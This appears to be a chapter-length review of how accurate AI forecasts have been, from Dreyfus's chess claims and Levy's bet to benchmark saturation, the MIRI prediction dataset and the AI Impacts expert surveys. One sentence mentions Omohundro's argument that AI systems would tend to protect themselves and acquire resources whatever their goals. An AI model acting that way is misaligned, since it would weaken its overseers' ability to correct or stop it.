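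Crude definitions were more useful than the argument implied. A program doesn't need a complete definition of danger if it can play out the next several captures and check which side has lost a piece. The further ahead it looks, the simpler its evaluation of the final position can be.

In 1967 Seymour Papert, author of *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, later known as Mac Hack. Dreyfus lost badly. According to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), Dreyfus had called himself a rank amateur, so the result showed only that a program could beat a weak player. A newsletter printed the game under his statement that no program could play "even amateur chess". He protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That is true of the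 sentence, but he had also claimed that programs were near a limit, which was a prediction.

Papert argued that if the chess program Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus's method for finding the limit of what machines can do had failed. If it was not significant because it hadn't won the world championship, Papert argued, then the limit lay beyond what most people can do and was a weak objection to AI research.

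Papert also thought Dreyfus had mistaken a difference of degree for a difference of kind. Dreyfus classed checkers, but not chess, as fully programmable. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. At those averages, a program that searches every line six moves deep must examine 7⁶, or about 118,000, lines in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. That is a factor of about 6,200, which thirteen doublings of computing speed would more than cover.

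Papert's own expectations were sometimes wrong too. In 1969 he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, which many readers took as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he admitted that even in 1985 he would not have believed such networks were about to become the center of discussion in the field.

### A sceptic who set a date

David Levy, a Scottish chess master, beat McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would do so in a match by then, and McCarthy and Donald Michie took the bet together. Papert and others joined later. In 1978 Levy played the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, and won by 3½ points to 1½, losing one game.

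The bet was a much better forecast than Dreyfus's boundary because it specified an opponent, a result and a date. Levy also claimed less than Dreyfus, since he could believe that computers would beat him in 1985 and still expect to win the bet. The program Deep Thought finally beat him in December 1989, eleven years after McCarthy's deadline, winning all four games.

Levy's predictions beyond the ten years were less accurate. In 1976 he was tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century, and wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988.

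### Lighthill and Hofstadter

In 1973 James Lighthill, a leading expert on fluid dynamics, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council to help it decide what to fund. He claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject, as McCarthy noted in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Lighthill found the results in chess discouraging because, after some 25 years of work, the best programs played only as well as experienced amateurs. He attributed this to the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply too fast for a general search to handle.

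Lighthill's description of chess programs was fair in 1973, and Levy's victory five years later supports it. His forecast was about AI research, which he divided into practical automation, the computer study of the brain, and a middle category that included intelligent robots. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he expected the first two to merge into engineering and psychology within 25 years, and researchers to abandon the third. Researchers did not abandon it. Deep Blue, which pushed search further than he thought practical, also won 24 years after the report, just within that period.

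In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no specialized chess program would be able to beat the best human players. He thought a program that could beat them would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. He believed that playing chess at the highest level drew on too much of what makes people human for a specialized program to manage it. Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess, refuted this in 1997 by defeating the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

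### A hundred years for Go

Less than three months after Deep Blue's win, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He had a good reason for thinking Go was much harder for machines than chess, since he believed a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing Go program within a few months. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than nineteen years later.

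Hut was comparing the programs of 1997 with strong players, and he could not have known about the two improvements that later closed the gap. The first, from 2006, was to judge a position by playing thousands of partly random games from it to the end. The second was neural networks. People who knew about the first improvement still expected too long a wait. In 2014, less than two years before the gap closed, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, though he added that he did not like to make predictions.

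### Tests that were meant to last

Recent underestimates often concern benchmarks, where scores make the error easier to measure. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be very hard. The best models solved fewer than 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who had seen some of the hardest problems, thought they would resist AI "for several years at least". Within six weeks OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model, although Epoch measured about 10% for the version OpenAI later released.

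Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problems in between; its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even so, Tier 4 was saturated 14 months after its release and less than two years after FrontierMath first came out.

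François Chollet's first two ARC tests stayed hard for AI models for very different lengths of time. He published the first in 2019, using the colored-grid puzzles described earlier, and language models made little progress on it for five years. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet then predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the next test, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person without training would score over 95%. When the test came out in March 2025, o3 scored about 3%, so Chollet was right about the gap but had overestimated the model. By December the best model had passed 50%.

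The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in small interactive worlds without instructions. People had solved every one of these worlds, but the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context.

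A dispute in 2025 shows how a forecast and its dismissal can both be partly wrong. In April Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that within a year AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics and replace the vast majority of programmers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, dismissed the forecast about mathematics, with some evidence on his side. That spring researchers had asked leading models to write proofs for the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, and most earned less than 5% of the marks. In July two companies' systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

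This alone did not settle the matter, because Olympiad problems have known answers, whereas graduate students have to find new results. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, though it warned that those without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. Schmidt's forecast about programmers failed outright, but if most of the manuscripts are correct, his date for mathematics was at worst slightly early, and Marcus was wrong about where mathematics was heading.

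### Redefining the goal

Hofstadter reacted to Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by telling the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping wings. Researchers call it the AI effect when people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Hofstadter had himself recorded a version of this idea in 1979, crediting the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

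By 1965, programs could follow some of the procedures that investment bankers used. Dreyfus wrote that these programs had no bearing on AI and merely showed that this kind of work was "sufficiently simple and stereotyped to be formalized". By that reasoning, no program's success could ever have any bearing on AI, because writing the program would prove that the task was simple.

The reply is that the tests were only ever meant as indicators. In 1957 every good chess player was a person, who could also read, cook and argue, so it was natural to suppose that a machine which played well would have some of those abilities too. How strongly a pass supports general ability depends on the ratio

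P(pass | general ability) / P(pass | no general ability).

Before anyone had seen a narrow machine play chess like a champion, such play seemed very unlikely without general intelligence, and therefore strong evidence of it. Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine could play that well. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were learning from evidence. Deep Blue also did not fulfill Simon's prediction that machines would handle the whole range of problems that people can, since it could not even play checkers.

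Both sides have a point, but a critic who finds a reason only after the machine has succeeded deserves less trust than one who gave it beforehand. In June 2024 an interviewer asked Chollet whether a model that reached 80% on his first test within a year would amount to general AI. He said "quite possibly", but added that he wanted to see a model do it after training only on basic knowledge. Six months later o3 passed 80%, and he said it was not general AI. It had trained on some of the test's published examples, so it had not met his condition. He also predicted a score on a new test before anyone had the results.

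Hofstadter predicted that winning at chess would take general intelligence. The discovery that it doesn't proved him wrong, whatever one thinks of chess as an indicator, because a prediction should be judged as its author wrote it.

### The list, and what is missing from it

| Forecast | Direction | Size of error by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: fool 30% of interrogators by about 2000 | overestimate | 14 to 25 years |
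| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955: a significant advance in one summer | probably overestimate | no agreed measure |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion by 1967 | overestimate | 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem by 1967 | overestimate | at least 29 years |
| Simon, 1965: any human work by 1985 | overestimate | 41 years so far |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers near their limit in chess | underestimate | no date; a program beat him in 1967 and the champion in 1997 |
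| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | overestimate | about 30 years so far |
| Levy, 1968: no program beats him by 1978 | correct | none |
| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence by 1978 | overestimate, if he said it | 48 years so far |
| Lighthill, 1973: researchers abandon intelligent robots by 1998 | underestimate | no date for success |
| Hofstadter, 1979: no specialized program beats everyone at chess | underestimate | no date; refuted after 18 years |
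| Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years or more for Go | underestimate | about 81 years |
| Tao, 2024: FrontierMath resists for several years | underestimate | a year or more |
| Schmidt, 2025: most programmers replaced by 2026 | overestimate | still open-ended |
| Marcus, 2025: dismissal of Schmidt on mathematics | probably underestimate | depends on the test |

Hut's error is much larger in years than Simon and Newell's about chess, but the two are similar as ratios. Simon and Newell's milestone took four times as long as they forecast, and Hut's took about a fifth as long as he forecast.

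This table can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out forgotten forecasts. A dozen failures would mean an error rate of 80% if the same people published fifteen forecasts clear enough to check, but only 2% if they published six hundred. Many entries are famous because an opponent publicized them. Dreyfus quoted Simon's list to argue that AI was stagnating, and Papert publicized Dreyfus's defeat to discredit him. The entries also overlap, since three are Simon's and four are about chess. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to collect forecasts by a fixed rule, whether or not they came true.

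## Collections of dated predictions of human-level AI

In the early 2010s, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 for predictions about AI, famous or not, and found 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. The collection leaves out people who never published their opinions, but it is still much better than a list of quotations remembered because they were embarrassing.

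### Turning statements into dates

Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction any claim that narrows down what to expect of the future, including conditional claims and claims of impossibility. Only the dated ones could go on a graph, and even those were hard to compare. Armstrong read through them and gave each a single year, the "median" estimate for human-level AI, by these rules:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
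- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the only date was for a somewhat weaker AI, or for a superintelligent one, he used it unchanged.

Assigning dates to some phrases required judgment. "Within thirty years" could be read as a range, with its midpoint fifteen years ahead, or as a deadline thirty years ahead.

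AI Impacts later reanalyzed the collection in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and noted a drawback of the midpoint rule. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the rule can put them fifty years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This has the opposite drawback, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. On the same edited data, the median date was 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 by AI Impacts' method.

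### How often people say twenty years

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. The others varied widely, and Armstrong and Sotala often found gaps of fifty years between them. Seven gave dates after 2100. One explanation they discuss for the most common range is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important now, but nobody can prove it wrong during the researcher's current career.

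The saying that AI is always twenty years away matches the most common prediction, but nearly two-thirds of predictors gave a different one. The midpoint rule may have added to the cluster around twenty years, since it can convert "within forty years" to twenty.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had put human-level AI about as many years away as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The worry is reasonable, but fifteen cases are few, and because human-level AI had not arrived, only predictions that were too early could be checked. The similarity suggests that people in 2010 were guessing in the same way as people in 1960. It doesn't show that their guesses were as bad, because "twenty years from now" meant 1980 to someone writing in 1960 and 2030 to someone writing in 2010.

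### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala found that expert predictions resembled those of non-experts, with no indication that expertise improved them. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014, reporting a standard deviation of 26 years for expert dates and 27 for non-expert dates, excluding dates after 2100.

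The result came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data recorded how each predictor had arrived at the date, not whether the predictor was an expert. Eight columns covered methods such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

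"Expert authority" apparently meant that a prediction rested on the unexplained judgment of an expert, either the predictor or someone a non-expert predictor had relied on. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert. AI Impacts names Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel as apparent examples. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who quoted Minsky in 1970, was counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons only on some occasions.

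The comparison therefore can't show whether experts know more than other people about when AI will arrive. The findings of wide disagreement and a cluster around twenty years still hold, because neither depends on the faulty labels. A more general argument in the paper also holds. Studies of expert judgment have found that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on a date for human-level AI until the date has passed. This is a good reason to distrust an expert's date, but not a reason to think a layperson's is at least as good.

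After the error was discovered, Armstrong made a new comparison using AI Impacts' categories, which separate researchers working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. He calculated the share of each group's predictions that fell in each of two ranges.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
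| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except the last favored dates 10 to 25 years away. The preference is weak among AI researchers outside AGI, since almost as many of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The cluster at 10 to 25 years comes mostly from AGI researchers and futurists, so the original view that experts and laypeople alike said "twenty years" was wrong.

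### Who predicts early

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 for its reanalysis. It removed duplicates, survey results that the collectors had entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that it thought came from biased sources. It also added a few predictions that the collectors had missed.

Six predictions in the edited collection date from before 1980, and all of them named a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is

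(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

The earliest public predictions were probably unusually optimistic. After that, the predicted wait for human-level AI hardly changed. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 looked similar. But most of the predictions were made within a twenty-year span, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

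Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about how close their goal is. People who already expect general AI soon are also likely to be the ones who choose to work on it. The data can't separate these explanations, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier.

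AI Impacts also compared public predictions with seven surveys of roughly similar people. Three surveys gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the public predictions. AI Impacts put the overall difference at about a decade. It had expected a difference because people who volunteer a prediction often have something exciting to say, while surveys also reach people who would never have written an article about AI. The true difference may be larger, because someone who publicly agrees that AI will exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060, even if that person expects it by 2040.

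### The Maes-Garreau claim

Kurzweil, who has long predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, will turn 81 that year. According to the so-called Maes-Garreau law, people typically predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, early enough to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* formulated the law in 2007 and named it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

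If the law were strictly true, older people would predict much shorter waits for AI. For example, if everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive when they reached that age, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which means that age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits.

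For their own test, Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancies for the people behind 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) had named a year within five years of their expected death. A few extremely distant dates can obscure a pattern when it is measured by correlation, but not when it is measured by this kind of count. Some people may still let the hope of living to see AI influence their dates, but most do not place its arrival at the end of their lives.

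### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when they expected human-level AI. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers with a median of fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years that most later surveys have found. The poll seems to have offered only five choices, so some who chose fifty years may have expected it in thirty-five.

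The poll makes early optimism look less widespread, and it covers far more people than the other early predictions. The original collection counted the whole poll as one prediction, alongside only eleven others from before 1980. Simon's forecast of twenty years and the three to eight years that *Life* attributed to Minsky were therefore not typical of researchers in 1972. Researchers may have become more cautious since the 1950s, or those who spoke in public may always have been more optimistic than their colleagues. It is hard to tell which, because nobody is known to have polled the field in the 1950s.

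Michie's article suggests how a researcher could be excited about the field and still expect to wait fifty years. He was impressed by a program that identified certain organic compounds better than chemists with doctorates. He also thought simple working models of a complete thinking system were "not very far off". But he explained that going to the tobacconist's and back would be much harder for a machine than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon, because stairs, doors and weather are so unpredictable. He treated the time from primitive models to near-human performance as a separate question, and wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting it.

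Researchers can also benefit from predicting distant dates. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of a small meeting that Michie attended in June 1972, argues that the participants were being disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about AI's effects on society, and that threats to their funding were one reason they said it. The meeting doesn't explain the poll's results, since the poll had many more respondents, but it shows that researchers didn't always gain by promising quick results.

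When Grace wrote in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The fifty-year date passed in 2022 without human-level AI, and more than a third of the answers could still prove right. If the respondents who chose fifty years meant it as a median date and not a deadline, a four-year delay is well within what they should have expected.

### Kurzweil's graded predictions

Kurzweil published enough dated predictions for graders to score them separately. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and covers much more than AI. Armstrong and colleagues included it in their 2014 study of five famous predictions, along with the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's 1965 paper, Searle's Chinese room, and Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. They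 thought Omohundro had shown that this could happen, but not that it was very likely. They drew from Searle the prediction that programs built on labeled symbols would not succeed, and judged it correct.

Nine volunteers rated 172 statements taken from Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, assigned in random order, on a scale from true to false. They could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". The online write-up *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports that a second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the forecasts more harshly, although that test was not randomized. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he called 89 of these "entirely correct".

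Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

| Year predicted | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 6% |
| 2009 | nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | volunteers | 24% | 65% |

The remaining ratings were "cannot decide". The drop from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil was less accurate at twenty years than at ten, though the two sets of statements were different. One reader who had seen the 2009 results allowed for a drop but still expected a better score for 2019. Another reader noted that Kurzweil's forecast of computer chips made from carbon nanotubes was completely wrong, and that several of his software forecasts, including live captions on glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come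 true only in the previous few years.

Some of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from how graders count them. He predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast earned half its points even though its main claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a score, because a failed forecast with several consequences can be counted as four errors instead of one.

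It is also hard to say whether 42% is a good score. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because most specific statements about the world ten years ahead are false, so random guessing would score much lower. But they had no other forecaster from 1999 to compare him with, and some of his statements may have looked obvious at the time. They concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgment, since he graded himself so generously.

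### Technology forecasts in general

Other researchers have graded forecasts about technology of all kinds. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel check 100 forecasts of innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. The panel judged just under half of them good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

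Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues studied a broader set of forecasts in 2013 to find out what made them accurate. Of nine characteristics, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Fye and her colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, which is evidence against a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate technology.

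Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported in 2018 that forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 had been quite accurate. As in Albright's study, the forecasters did better on information technology than on machines with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. This is encouraging for forecasts of computing, but human-level AI is not a typical computing forecast. Computers had been getting steadily faster and cheaper for decades, so a forecaster in 1967 or 1995 could extend the trend, but there was no agreed measure of how far machines were from human-level intelligence.

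Reviewers disagree about how strictly to grade predictions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky reviewed a set of graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded that futurists' track record seemed fine, though Heinlein's was poor. Later that year Dan Luu, a software engineer, objected that such grading gave too much credit to vague or obvious predictions. He checked well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that every one with predictions clear enough to grade had a poor record. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at under 10%, far below what either group of volunteers had found for his predictions about 2009.

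## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led every round and kept the wording almost unchanged, so the answers show how researchers' expectations changed as AI improved. The collections of dated predictions rarely show how the same kind of people answered the same question again a few years later. The dates for some of the survey's shorter-range forecasts have now passed.

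### Four rounds

In the first two rounds, Grace and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In each round from 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results of the latest round in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, researchers had answered in December 2024, and the paper analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, leaving out those from people invited by mistake.

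For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averages the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
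| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(The 2059 comes from the first report on that round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The later journal article gives 2060.)

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, researchers' forecast of the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers moving the forecast date earlier. If the wait had stayed at 45 years, the date would have moved eight years later. Most of the revision came in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT, when the date moved twelve years earlier. It had moved two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, and it moved another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

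An older survey makes the trend look less steady. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2024 answer is close to what this other group had said more than a decade before. The two surveys are hard to compare, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing every task. Some of their respondents had also attended a conference on general AI, and such people tend to name earlier dates.

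Other answers in the AI Impacts survey moved later, at least for a while. The date for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier again. The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2025 to 2029 and then back to 2027. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

Some of this lateness is mechanical. Suppose a researcher thinks that machines have the same chance of mastering a task each year until they succeed, with a median wait of eight years. If six years pass without success and the researcher learns nothing else, the median wait is still eight years, so the forecast date has moved six years later even though the researcher made no mistake. Forecasts can also move later for tasks that machines have already mastered, because Grace and her colleagues kept such tasks on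 the list and the questions covered only future dates. If researchers in 2016 expected machines to master a task by 2020 and machines did so in 2019, researchers surveyed in 2023 still could not give a date before 2023.

### Revision in one direction

Three revisions of the HLMI date, all towards an earlier year, suggest that researchers kept reacting too little to what they saw. The reasoning is that a forecaster who uses evidence well can't predict the direction of the next change of mind. If *p* is the probability someone gives an event today and *p*′ the probability after the next piece of news, then

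*p* = the average of *p*′ over all the news that might come, weighted by how likely each piece is.

A person who expects to be more confident next year already has a reason to be more confident now. This rule is exact for probabilities but only approximate for median dates, which drift later as time passes without the predicted event. A series of surveys with successively earlier median dates is therefore slightly more surprising than it would be without that drift.

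Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are still only weak evidence of bias. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in eight. A good forecaster can also have a run of surprises. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path and 80% that it is on a slow one. Each year brings a striking advance with probability 2/3 on the fast path and 1/3 on the slow one. After three striking years, the correct probability of the fast path rises from 20% to 33%, then 50%, then 67%. All three revisions go the same way, though none of the earlier figures was a mistake. This forecaster would see three such years in a row about 9% of the time.

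The surveys can't show whether respondents moved their forecasts as far as the evidence justified, because a forecaster who moved only half that far would produce a similar series. The respondents also weren't the same people each time, and much of the change in 2023 and 2024 probably had a single cause, the unexpected success of language models. HLMI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether 2061 was a worse forecast than 2042.

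### Every task and every occupation

In each round, researchers put FAOL much later than HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the probability of FAOL by any year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. The answers imply that it is lower, so either one set is badly wrong or respondents understood the questions differently.

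thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the combination hard to take seriously. He asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people, and then several generations in which the world hardly uses it, with AI doing the AI research for two of them.

Grace and her colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they point to differences in the questionnaire. People who got the HLMI question had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who got the FAOL question first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The occupations named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by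 science and health care.

Respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace people. The question includes the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but even Sarma and colleagues, who study such forecasts professionally, describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their specialty had covered since they joined it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years to human level, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But a specialty such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

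### Years, probabilities and curves

How a question is asked affects forecasts almost as much as which milestone it asks about. In 2023, answers from respondents who named years for fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers from those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance within 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in the raw answers. When asked for the year with a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 years from now. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%, and the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years.

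Each person got one version of the question at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. Many respondents probably had no date in mind and made one up from the numbers in the question. The headline date combines answers to both versions, so it depends partly on the decision to give each version to half the sample.

By contrast, the choice of curve hardly changes the result. The survey team fits each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the answers but often misses the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that match all three answers, and the combined forecast barely changed.

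The combined forecast depends on how people's answers are combined. If five researchers give FAOL by 2060 chances of 0%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 90%, the mean is about 23% and the median is 2%. Real opinion on FAOL is split in roughly this way. For the years from 2080 to 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty. The survey team averages probabilities, and its average chance of FAOL reaches 80% only in 2843, because some respondents think FAOL will take many centuries or never happen.

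Adamczewski prefers to take the median and pool the two questions about human-level AI, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better method, and advises against quoting any single year. The same 2023 answers can thus support 2047, 2073 or a date after 2100, a wider spread than the total change in the forecasts since 2016.

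The changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, since any distortion from the method is likely to be similar each time. The changes also appear in the answers before any curve is fitted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median answer for an even chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 100 years. In 2023, respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of 70.

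### Milestones that have come due

Researchers also gave dates for narrower tasks, some of which can be checked. The table uses the 2016 medians, the oldest in the series.

| Task | 2016 median | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | people were still ahead | overestimate |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | about right |
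| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | robots were still much slower in 2024 | overestimate |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but not from video | disputed |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | language models do so for many languages | about right |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | underestimate, if the wording allows it |
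| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could by 2023 | underestimate |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | driverless trucks began work on a Texas route in 2025 | open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | a DeepSeek model outscored them in 2025 | underestimate |

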